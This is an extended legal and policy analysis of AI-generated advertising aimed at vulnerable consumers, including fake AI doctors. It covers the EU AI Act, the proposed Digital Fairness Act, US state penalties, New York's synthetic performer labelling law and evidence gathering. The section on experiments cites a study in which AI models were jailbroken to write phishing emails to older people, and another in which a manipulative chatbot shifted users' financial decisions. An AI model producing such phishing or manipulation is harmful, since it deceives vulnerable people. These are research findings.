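The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright. One is the exploitation of vulnerable people, under Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an authority must prove four conditions and a plausible causal link between them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

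One condition is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This is easy to meet, because a seller or an ad agency can be the user. What the AI has to do is less clear. The guidelines refer to exploitation "enabled by the AI system", and their advertising examples mostly involve software that selects or personalises. A seller who generates one fake doctor and buys ordinary ad space could argue that the exploitation came from the ad's script and that the AI was only used to create the doctor's face.

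The system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Age covers children and older people. Disability means a long-term impairment. The social or economic situation is normally something lasting, such as extreme poverty, but under the guidelines temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may also count. Loneliness does not count because anyone can experience it, and grief would presumably be excluded for the same reason. The guidelines also exclude targeting by broad variables such as a person's brand of phone or travel habits, even though these give some indication of income.

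The exploitation must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The impact must be substantial, but intent is not necessary. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), which bans manipulative techniques, Article 5(1)(b) does not require an appreciable impairment of a person's ability to make an informed decision, because the groups it protects already have less capacity to resist.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the relevant factors, including severity, scale, the victims' vulnerability, duration and reversibility. Buying a single €40 bottle of capsules would probably not count as significant harm unless the buyer gave up a necessary medicine for it. For older people, the guidelines mention expensive medical treatments,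 unnecessary insurance and deceptive investments that use up savings.

The guidelines' clearest advertising example is an algorithm that directs ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial straits. The example meets every condition because the lender uses a predictive system, the targets are in a specific economic situation, despair makes them more likely to accept, and the loan causes serious financial harm. If the same algorithm offered those people a fairly priced loan, the case would fail because the harm condition would not be met.

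A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation or exploitation. The guidelines add that using AI to personalise ads to users' preferences is not inherently manipulative. An ad that meets all four conditions is still illegal, but an authority cannot treat personalisation as proof of exploitation.

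The lender who sends an offer at midnight after a missed rent payment is a borderline case. One missed payment may not amount to a specific economic situation, although chronic over-indebtedness might. Article 5(1)(a) could fit better, because the guidelines call it manipulation when a system secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products at the moment they are most likely to buy.

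National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban in Article 5(1)(b), with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. None appears to have published a decision under it by early December 2026, most likely because the same conduct usually also breaks consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the AI Act's threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. For most AI-generated ads, the AI Act is therefore better as an additional claim than as the main one.

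### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, carry over its substance and add new rules for digital markets. A regulation applies directly, without national laws to implement it, and related proposals would let the Commission enforce some of the rules itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions, so the proposal is not law.

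According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal replaces "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" in Article 5(3) with disability, age, credulity, and any personal misfortune or other circumstance grave enough to "impair the consumer's judgment". The drafters took the last item from the existing rule on aggressive practices. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances and not just from belonging to a category.

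Under the new vulnerability test, a claimant need only show that the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the vulnerability, not that the trader was aware of the misfortune, as the rule on aggressive practices requires. A lender whose software had recorded the missed rent would probably not avoid liability under this test by saying that no employee had looked at the record.

The table compares how the three tests would probably treat some common circumstances. Where a text doesn't address a circumstance or is unclear about it, the entry is an interpretation.

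| Circumstance | Article 5(3) now | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Article 5(3) as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 or 80 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Long-term disability | Covered as infirmity | Covered | Covered |
| Serious but short illness | Probably covered as infirmity | Probably not covered | Covered if it impairs judgement |
| Over-indebtedness | Not listed | May be covered | Covered if it impairs judgement |
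| Recent bereavement | Not listed | Probably not covered | Covered if it impairs judgement |
| Loneliness | Not listed | Not covered | Uncertain |

The new wording could be narrower in one respect. A patient with a short illness can currently rely on "physical infirmity", which has no explicit severity requirement, but under the proposal would have to show a disability or a circumstance serious enough to impair judgement.

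Article 12 would prohibit traders from using profiling to target ads when they know with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when they use the GDPR's special categories of data. In effect, it would extend the Digital Services Act's limits on such ads beyond platforms. A diet company would probably break it by using customers' quiz answers about their health to choose which ads to email them.

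Article 13 would ban traders from using profiling to personalise prices in a way that is "reasonably likely to cause harm" if they know with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. An authority would have to prove the profiling, the trader's knowledge and the likely harm. As in the Digital Services Act, neither article would require traders to process more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. The blog concludes that this, together with the reasonable-certainty threshold, makes the bans "narrower than the headlines suggest".

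Article 12 also omits a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, although the preferred option in the accompanying impact assessment included one. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reported that the Commission was looking at situations in which personalised advertising and pricing target consumers' vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes its mandate as covering online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

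A lender that knows a customer is over-indebted could break Article 13 by charging her a harmful personalised price, but Article 12 would not stop it from using the same knowledge to choose her ads, because debt is not a special category of data. An authority could still challenge the ads under the reworded Article 5(3), but it would have to prove distortion case by case, which a specific ban would not require.

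### Protection against privacy

Consumer groups argue that sellers already know who is vulnerable. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a March 2026 checklist from BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer organisations, describes a trade in profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". It calls for a ban on any personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities and suggests considering a general ban on ads based on tracking. *Eine verpasste Chance* (Dachwitz, 2026), a commentary for the German digital-rights outlet netzpolitik.org, calls the proposal a missed opportunity because it leaves the advertising industry's data trade largely alone. The outlet had earlier found that the industry sorts people into segments such as gambling addiction.

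Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the civil-liberties network European Digital Rights, objects to treating vulnerable people as a separate class. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she argues that exhaustion, money trouble or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states and adapt to them. This describes well what targeting software can do, but it is harder to turn into a legal test, because an authority would still have to prove that a particular buyer was vulnerable at the time.

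The industry's main objection is that traders cannot protect vulnerable people without identifying them. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that the wider definition could force services to monitor users' behaviour and process sensitive information. That would conflict with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that an organisation should process no more personal data than it needs. CIPL, a company-funded privacy think tank, calls this a paradox. For example, a betting ad may harm only people with an addiction, but the advertiser would have to know who they are to avoid showing it to them.

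This objection is strong against a duty to screen audiences. A betting company that wanted to be sure of excluding addicts would need intrusive data, and a leak of that data would harm the same people. The objection is much weaker against a ban on exploiting what a trader already knows. A company that buys a segment labelled "fragile senior" can stop using it without learning anything more. Articles 12 and 13 follow this distinction by disclaiming any duty to process additional data. CCIA's concern is stronger for the reworded Article 5(3), which depends on what a trader should have foreseen and could make a cautious company feel that it has to check whether consumers are vulnerable.

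CIPL would prefer to define unfair conduct more precisely rather than define vulnerable people. This would work well against fake doctors and invented patients, which mislead buyers whatever their condition. It would do less about a truthful offer that is harmful only because of who receives it. The law firm Osborne Clarke argues in *Digital Regulation* that the existing tests are flexible enough and that new benchmarks could confuse people about which one applies. That argument is more convincing for age and illness, which the directive covers, than for debt, which it does not mention.

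### Targeted audiences in US law

The FTC Act has no separate category of vulnerable consumers, but under the deception test the agency considers the group that a seller targets. In practice, it needs evidence of the targeting, such as instructions to an ad platform, the chosen avatar or the script, and must then explain how that group would understand the ad. The standard can also help a seller, because under the FTC's 1983 statement the agency would judge a drug ad aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

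Targeting vulnerable consumers makes deception easier to prove, but it does not increase the amount the FTC can recover. It is also not discrimination in itself, and a court rejected a discrimination claim over ads in *Bouck v. Meta*.

Several states increase penalties when the victim is older or disabled. As of 2025, California's Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and an additional $2,500 if the victim is 65 or older or disabled. When deciding on the additional penalty, the court considers whether the seller knew or should have known that it was directing its conduct at such people, whether they lost things like a home or retirement savings, and whether they were more vulnerable than others and suffered substantial damage.

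Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The maximum rises to $15,000 if the seller victimised, or tried to victimise, someone who is 60 or older or has a disability, and knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Because an attempt is enough, Florida can seek the higher penalty for an ad that an older person saw and ignored.

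Suppose a seller used an invented doctor to make 1,000 sales in one state, 400 to people 65 or older and 600 to people under 60 without disabilities. If the court treats each sale as one violation, the maximum penalties are as follows.

| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Without the addition | 1,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 million | 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million |
| Extra for 400 older buyers | 400 × $2,500 = $1 million | 400 × $5,000 = $2 million |
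| With the addition | $3.5 million | $12 million |

The addition increases the maximum by 40% in California and 20% in Florida, though a court may award much less. An investigator has reason to collect buyers' ages early, since without them the state cannot show which sales qualify.

California also allows larger awards to older and disabled people who sue for themselves. Under its Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a court can award them up to $5,000 on top of their other remedies if they suffered substantial physical, emotional or economic damage. A separate provision lets courts triple certain awards in cases over unfair practices against older or disabled people. The California Supreme Court held in *Clark v. Superior Court* (2010) that this provision applies only to remedies meant to punish or deter, so courts cannot use it to triple a simple refund.

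### Experiments on who is persuaded

Laws that single out older consumers are based on the assumption that age makes people easier to deceive, but there is less evidence of this for AI-generated messages than the laws suggest. The FTC's loss reports also complicate that assumption, since younger adults report losing money more often than older adults.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% (about 12 people) fell for at least one. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The result shows that AI-written messages can deceive some older people under realistic conditions, but the study had no younger comparison group, so it doesn't show whether older people are more susceptible.

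Other experiments found large effects in adults not selected for vulnerability. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss decisions with a chatbot. In financial decisions, 62% of those who talked to a manipulative version shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 36% of those who talked to a neutral one. This suggests that a conversational sales agent could distort the behaviour of an average consumer. If so, an authority might not need the vulnerability test. But people may be more careful with their own savings than they were in the experiment.

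The evidence on personalisation is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues ran debates with 900 participants. When the AI had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and employment, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between humans. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested almost 77,000 people and found that personalisation added less than one percentage point. The second study is far larger, so it is probably the better guide to the average effect. Both studies concerned political and social issues, and neither tested whether an ad that exploits debt or fear of illness works better on people who have those problems.

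None of these four experiments was designed to compare people who are ill or in debt with people who are not. A claimant has little evidence to cite on how AI-generated messages in particular affect ill or indebted consumers.

In a legal case, general experiments of this kind are most useful for showing that a seller should have foreseen a risk, or that a technique can change decisions. They cannot prove that a particular ad misled a particular group. To show that, an authority could run a copy test of the actual ad on people from the targeted group and on a comparison group. If 40% of older viewers and 30% of younger ones mistook an invented doctor for a real one, the test would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The seller's own sales figures for each version of the ad, broken down by age, would be cheaper and more persuasive.

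## Using laws that require AI-generated ads to be labelled

Proving that an ad misled a particular group of buyers can take surveys, sales data and expert witnesses. Under a labelling law, the authority only has to show that the ad contains an AI-generated person and lacks the required notice, and it can win even if every claim in the ad is true. New York has had such a law since 9 June 2026, and the European Union since 2 August 2026.

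### New York's synthetic performer law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, backed it, while Amazon and Microsoft opposed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025). The union's role may help explain why the law covers only AI figures that replace human performers.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires anyone who deals in a product or service and creates an ad for it to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer in the ad. A synthetic performer is a digital figure, made with generative AI or other software, that is meant to look like a human performer but is not recognisable as any identifiable real one. The definition covers an invented cardiologist who talks to the camera, but not a deepfake of a real cardiologist, because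 people could recognise him. He may still have a claim under New York's separate law on using someone's likeness in advertising without consent.

The law firm Davis+Gilbert reads the duty as covering ad agencies as well as advertisers. It is less clear whether it covers affiliate marketers. Harry Chang made his own video, but Ambrosia sells the capsules, so he could argue that he does not "deal in" them. The state could reply that earning a commission on every sale counts as dealing in them. If a court sided with Chang, and Ambrosia had no part in creating the video, the law might not hold anyone responsible for the video.

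The duty also applies only to a person who has actual knowledge that the ad contains a synthetic performer. Chang would have that knowledge, since he generated the woman on the stage himself. A brand that buys finished videos may not, and suspicion would not be enough. The state would need evidence such as a message that discusses the avatar or an invoice from an AI tool. This condition protects a small shop that buys stock footage in good faith, but it also favours a seller who deliberately avoids asking whether a performer is synthetic.

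The law exempts audio ads and ads in which AI only translates a human performer's words. Ads for films, games and other expressive works are also exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other media are not liable for carrying an unlabelled ad. The law also does not change Section 230, the federal rule that protects online services from liability for content that others create.

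The law does not define "conspicuously", so it is unclear whether a small caption under a video would comply. Two months after the law took effect, Neumann (2026), in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, still described several provisions as open to interpretation.

The law also does not name an enforcer or expressly give anyone the right to sue, as the law firm Croke Fairchild notes in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*. A buyer or a competitor such as Humann would therefore have difficulty suing under it. The firm expects the state's Attorney General to enforce it with general powers, including Executive Law 63(12), which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business. These powers let the Attorney General ask a court to order the seller to stop.

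### What counts as one violation

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for any later one, but the law does not define a violation. As Croke Fairchild points out, the count could depend on the number of ads, placements or days. A seller that runs 1,000 unlabelled versions of a fake-doctor ad could owe $1,000 if they count as a single first violation, or almost $5 million if each version counts separately.

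| How the court counts | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign is one violation | 1 × $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Each ad is a violation, but the higher rate applies only after an earlier ruling | 1,000 × $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each ad is a violation, and the higher rate applies from the second ad | $1,000 + 999 × $5,000 | $4,996,000 |

The state has a good argument for counting each ad separately, because the law's wording requires the disclosure in the advertisement rather than once per campaign. A seller would answer that versions with different captions or music are still the same advertisement, and that courts often resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour. A court might also compromise, for example by counting the invented people. If 40 AI-generated faces had played the same fictional doctor, the penalty on that count would be $196,000.

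If the campaign counts as one violation, the law will hardly deter anyone. Chang says he earned $67,420 from a single video, and the $1,000 penalty is about 1.5% of that. A court order to label future ads would then matter more than the penalty, since a seller who ignored it would risk contempt of court.

### Marks and labels under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act places one transparency duty on the companies that make AI tools and another on the businesses that use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain both.

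A provider, meaning the company that offers a tool under its own name, must ensure that software can recognise the tool's output as AI-generated. The provider can use a watermark hidden in the image or sound, information stored in the file, or a combination of methods. It must also give people who see the content a way to detect the mark. The duty has applied to newly released tools since 2 August 2026, and providers of tools already on the market had until 2 December to comply. It covers tools such as Google's Veo 3 and the avatar generator HeyGen.

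These marks could help an investigator who suspects that a doctor in an ad is not real, because a detector might confirm this in minutes. Failing to find a mark would prove little, because the marks only have to be as robust as is technically feasible and the Commission merely encourages platforms to preserve them. A mark also would not reveal who made the ad, because the Commission says that providers should not process information about a creator's identity for this purpose. A mark in Chang's video would show that software had generated the woman, but not that Chang had used it.

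The deployer, meaning the business or professional that uses the AI tool, is responsible for telling viewers. It must label a deepfake by the time people first encounter it, and they must be able to see or hear the label without special software. A notice in the terms of use is not enough. If viewers are likely to join a video partway through, the deployer may need to repeat the opening label later. It can use a platform's own labelling tool if the resulting label is clear.

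Companies and individuals in an advertising chain may each claim that someone else was the deployer. Under the guidelines, a company is responsible for what its employees and freelancers generate on its behalf and under its control, so a supplement brand whose own editors make ten AI videos a day would be a deployer. If a brand commissions an agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, the agency would be the deployer and the brand would not. An affiliate who chooses his own tools would normally be a deployer too. He would still be covered if he lived in New Zealand but foresaw that people in the EU would see the ad, and the Commission counts posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as directing it at the EU. A platform that only displays other people's ads is not a deployer.

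### Whether an invented doctor is a deepfake

The AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that people could mistake for genuine or true. On a literal reading, an AI-generated doctor who resembles no real person is not a deepfake, so the seller would not have to label him.

The European Commission rejects that reading. In its view, the content only has to resemble someone who "can plausibly exist", and "persons" includes realistic AI-generated avatars and personas. An invented doctor with a normal face, voice and consulting room is therefore a deepfake, but talking mice in a cheese commercial are not.

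Under the guidelines, authorities should consider everyone the seller could expect to see the ad, including children and older people, and not just an average person. If the doctor would look real to older viewers, that may be enough to require a label, even if most viewers would notice the AI. Sellers also cannot expect the lighter labelling rules for evidently creative or satirical works to apply. The Commission's examples of content that does not qualify include a teleshopping-style video with simulated customers and a realistic synthetic influencer who tries out a sponsored product.

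The guidelines do not bind courts, however, and a seller has a serious argument based on the word "existing". The Commission's interpretation gives that word little effect, and a law that carries large fines should make clear what it covers. The best answer is that Article 50 is meant to reduce deception and fraud, and an invented doctor can deceive patients as effectively as a copied one. Until the Court of Justice decides, national authorities will probably follow the Commission. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says in *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026) that the purpose of the guidelines is to shape how these authorities enforce the law.

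An authority could reduce the legal risk by also examining how the ad shows the product. The Commission also counts an AI-generated image of a product as a deepfake if it could mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use. The capsules are a real product, so a generated scene in which they visibly dissolve fat might need a label whatever the court decides about the fictional doctor.

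A separate, narrower rule requires deployers to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, including public health. The Commission gives ordinary advertising copy as an example of text outside the rule, but only if the copy makes no claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. An AI-written article in which a fictional endocrinologist explains "menopausal fat" could therefore need a label. The seller could avoid the label by having a competent person review the substance, including the facts, and by taking editorial responsibility for the publication, but a real check of the facts would show that the endocrinologist does not exist.

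In early cases, it may be hard to prove when an ad was generated. The guidelines do not require labels on deepfakes generated before 2 August 2026, whereas for text the date of publication counts. A seller with a large stock of older videos could claim that all its current ads come from that stock, and the authority would need evidence such as account records from the AI tool to disprove this.

### The code of practice and the fines

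The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content in June 2026. Signing a code like this can simplify compliance once the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. Authorities then mainly check whether a signatory follows the code, and they may reduce a fine because of the measures it has taken. A company that does not sign must show another way that it marks or labels content properly, for example by comparing its methods with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

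This arrangement suits AI companies and large ad agencies, which want to know in advance what an authority will accept. It will probably have little direct effect on supplement sellers that invent doctors, because a business that hides its use of AI has no reason to sign a promise to disclose it.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A large company with Kilo's 2025 revenue of €404.3 million would face a maximum of €15 million, because 3% of its revenue is about €12.1 million. For a small seller with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum would be €60,000. The lower limit protects honest small businesses from ruin, but it also gives a short-lived seller with little recorded revenue little reason to fear the fine.

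National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties in most cases involving ads. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may file. A competitor or consumer group that could not sue under New York's law could therefore at least file a complaint in Europe.

### The same fake-doctor ad under both laws

Suppose a supplement seller wants to run an ad featuring a fictional cardiologist, and people in both New York and the EU will see it. The table compares the labelling duties for different ways of making the ad. The EU entries follow the European Commission's guidelines where those guidelines address the point.

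| How the seller makes the ad | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated cardiologist speaks in a video | Label required | Label required |
| AI copies a real cardiologist's face | No label under this law | Label required |
| An AI-generated cardiologist speaks in an audio ad | Exempt | Label required if listeners could take the voice as real |
| AI writes an article quoting the cardiologist, with no picture | No label | Label probably required without human review and editorial responsibility |
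| A human actor plays the cardiologist | No label | No label |
| An agency secretly uses AI, and the seller neither knows nor controls this | Seller not liable; agency may be | Seller not liable; agency must label |

New York's law is narrower, but it more clearly applies to the standard AI-generated video, because its definition was written to cover a figure who doesn't resemble any real person. In Europe, whether the law covers such a figure depends on a disputed interpretation of the word "existing".

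Neither law requires a label when the seller hires an actor or buys a stock photograph, even though the false recommendation is the same. General consumer law covers all six versions, which is one reason to require labelling in addition to the ban on deception rather than in place of it.

### What labels do to viewers

A label can protect only buyers who notice it and then judge the ad differently. In the deepfake experiment described earlier, the videos continued to influence even people who believed the warning. A person may accept that the cardiologist is AI-generated and still remember that the capsules are supposed to help the heart.

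Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that labels on AI images made false claims with human-made images more believable. If the same happens with ads, a stock photograph of a fake doctor would become more persuasive as more AI doctors carried labels. An illegally unlabelled AI doctor might benefit too, because viewers could assume that anything without a label was real. The study did not directly test this situation, which would arise if only some advertisers obeyed the law.

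As a side effect, the labels also make people more sceptical of true claims. A pharmacy that used a labelled avatar to give accurate advice about blood pressure would lose credibility, while a competitor that illegally left off the label would keep it.

It is uncertain how much a label would reduce purchases. Someone who doubts the doctor in an ad may still decide that a bottle of capsules is worth trying. Sellers could measure the effect by showing the same ad with and without a label and comparing sales. A fall in sales would not prove that the label had corrected a false belief, however. Buyers might have realised that no doctor recommended the product, or they might just dislike AI in advertising.

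### Easy proof and weak deterrence

The best argument for labelling laws is that they make cases simpler. An authority challenging the claim that TrimRx's product works might have to argue about clinical trials and whether they apply to a compounded drug. A labelling case requires proof only that the model in the ad was AI-generated, that the ad had no adequate label, and that the defendant was responsible for adding one. In New York, the authority must also prove that the defendant knew the model was AI-generated. An authority with few staff could bring many more labelling cases than cases about whether a product works.

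A label requirement can also leave an authority with less to prove in a deception case. A seller who labels an ad has admitted that the doctor on screen is not a real person, and leaving the label off breaks the labelling law. A labelled ad can still be illegal, because a label does not make a false claim true, and the European Commission tells authorities to ignore the label when they decide whether content breaks other laws.

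The main objection is that only honest advertisers will comply. People break every consumer law, so this alone is a poor reason to reject a labelling duty. The objection is stronger when the penalty is small or the seller is hard to find. A swindler who already risks prosecution for fraud is unlikely to worry about an extra $1,000 penalty. Meanwhile, a legitimate clothing shop may spend time and money labelling an ad whose AI-generated model misleads nobody about the clothes.

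Labelling is therefore most likely to work on companies that have something to lose, such as established brands, agencies and AI tool makers. A company like Kilo could face a substantial European fine. Against anonymous sellers, the machine-readable marks may be more useful than the duty to add a label, because they work without the seller's cooperation as long as the seller doesn't remove them.

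### The federal effort to displace state AI laws

Hours after Hochul signed New York's law, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It required the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and tied some federal broadband money to that list. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI output.

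Lawyers call this override preemption. A president cannot preempt state laws by executive order alone. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes, according to the law firm ZwillGen in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). The Justice Department established its task force in January 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). But almost a year after the order, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws was a statute, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

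The FTC voted 2–0 in July 2026 to seek comments on its proposed policy statement. The FTC's theory is that an AI company may deceive customers if it secretly distorts its system's answers for ideological reasons, because customers expect the system to be accurate. A state law that forces a company to do this could then conflict with the FTC Act, and the FTC described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had already replaced in May.

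Critics dispute the FTC's power to override state laws. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that the agency lacks this authority and has not shown why complying with the state laws would deceive anyone. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, says the FTC cannot displace state laws that Congress has left in place. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

Even if the FTC's theory is right, it does not fit New York's labelling law well. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that market AI systems, not companies that use them to advertise products such as capsules. New York's law also only requires advertisers to add a true statement, which they can do without changing what a model produces or deceiving anybody.

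The constitutional argument in the executive order is a more plausible threat. The order asks officials to identify laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers or deployers to disclose information. An advertiser that generates an avatar could count as a deployer. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) connects this part of the order to earlier challenges based on "compelled speech", the idea that the government may not make people say things.

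Advertisers have less protection from labelling requirements than most speakers. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the government may require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and are not unduly burdensome. New York could easily meet this standard when requiring a label on an ad that features an invented doctor. A challenger would have a better chance with a perfume ad in which a generated model only sets the mood, since buyers may not care whether she exists.

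Congress could decide whether states may require labels on AI-generated ads, but the leading bill would probably leave those laws alone. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for businesses that use AI, which should include a duty on advertisers to label their ads. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also keep any state law that is more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects for that version.

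## Collecting evidence and finding who is responsible

Whichever law an authority uses, it has to prove what the ad showed, whom it reached and who was behind it. Much of that evidence is on web pages that a seller can change in minutes, so an investigator should capture the ad before doing anything that might alert its makers. The investigator should then look for other versions, check the people in the ad, demand private records and trace the payments.

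Medvi, an American telehealth company, is a useful example because journalists have already done the part of this work that relies on public information. According to some websites, the FTC has sued the company, but the agency does not appear to have published a complaint or announced a case.

### A drug seller with two employees

Medvi markets compounded weight-loss drugs and other medicines online. eMarketer's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* gives its revenue as $401 million in 2025, with $1.8 billion projected for 2026. The New York Times profiled Medvi on 2 April and said the company had shared its accounts with the paper. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Medvi's only full-time employees are its founder, Matthew Gallagher, and his brother, although the company also uses contractors and outside agencies. Two white-label suppliers,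 CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handle the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance.

On 3 April Buntz searched Meta's Ad Library for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active ads, many of them under the names of doctors who do not appear to exist. One was "Professor Albust Dongledore". Another, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", had a Facebook page categorized as an "Entertainment website", which listed a Montana street address that Buntz could not match to a real place. Several personas used identical scripts.

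Business Insider published its own investigation, *Medvi, the AI-powered telehealth company, is fueled by ads from doctors* (Newsham, 2026). According to Buntz, the page of one supposed doctor had an Angolan phone number and an earlier link to a gospel musician, and another had ties to a clothing store in the Republic of Congo. Gallagher replied that Medvi's policy was either to disclose that a doctor was portrayed by an actor or AI or not to use such portrayals, and that it worked to take down affiliates' ads that broke this policy. He said affiliates accounted for "maybe 30%" of the advertising. After Business Insider raised the issue with him, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800.

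On 20 February, six weeks before the Times profile, the FDA issued a warning letter about medvi.io, a Medvi-branded website. The letter concerned how the site described its drugs, not the doctors in the ads.

### Capturing the ad before it disappears

A screenshot of the ad is rarely enough, so an investigator needs a recording with sound, the account name, any ad identification number, and the date, time and place of viewing. The landing page is just as important because it may contain the price, the subscription terms or a disclaimer that the seller will later rely on. Medvi's website, for example, states in fine print that people in its ads "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". The investigator should record every step from the ad to the checkout to show whether a buyer would have seen that line before paying.

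Clicking the ad on an ordinary phone is the best way to reach the landing page, because some advertisers use cloaking, showing a harmless page to reviewers and a different one to likely buyers. Clicking also preserves the full web address, which often contains a code the seller uses to identify which affiliate marketer to pay. One private lawsuit over emails promoting Medvi relies on such codes.

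The investigator should then calculate each file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. US federal courts accept a qualified person's certificate that a copy's hash matches the original's, so there is usually no need to call a witness just to prove that the copy is genuine.

Public web archives can fill gaps in the evidence. Harrison Dupré, in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, used archived pages to check what Medvi's main site, medvi.org, showed in December 2025, when the FDA reviewed medvi.io. The main site showed the same AI-generated images of Medvi-branded bottles that the FDA criticised on medvi.io, and they appear to have come down after the February warning. However, archives save pages irregularly and may miss images, videos and personalised content.

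### What ad libraries show

A platform's ad library is a searchable public collection of its ads. No US federal law requires one for ordinary commercial advertising, so platforms there decide what to include. In the EU, Article 39 of the Digital Services Act sets a minimum for what the largest platforms must include.

| | Meta's library, ordinary US ads | Large platforms' libraries, EU ads |
|---|---|---|
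| Period | While the ad is running | Until a year after it last ran |
| Advertiser | The page that ran it | The advertiser, and the payer if different |
| Targeting | Not shown | Main criteria, including for exclusion |
| People reached | Not shown | Total, with figures by country for targeted groups |
| Ad removed for breaking rules | Not shown | Reason for removal, but not the ad, advertiser or payer |
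| Sales and complaints | Not shown | Not shown |

If an investigator reports an ad featuring a fake doctor and the platform removes it, the evidence may disappear from the public ad library, even in Europe. Investigators therefore have to save a copy of the ad before reporting it.

Other gaps depend on the platform. Users can search Google's library by advertiser or website but not by the words in an ad, so it is of little use to someone who knows only the name of a fake doctor. Harry Chang's Rosabella video was a post that earned commission, so an American library of paid ads could omit it. The European rules also cover commercial posts, but only if their creators declare them as commercial.

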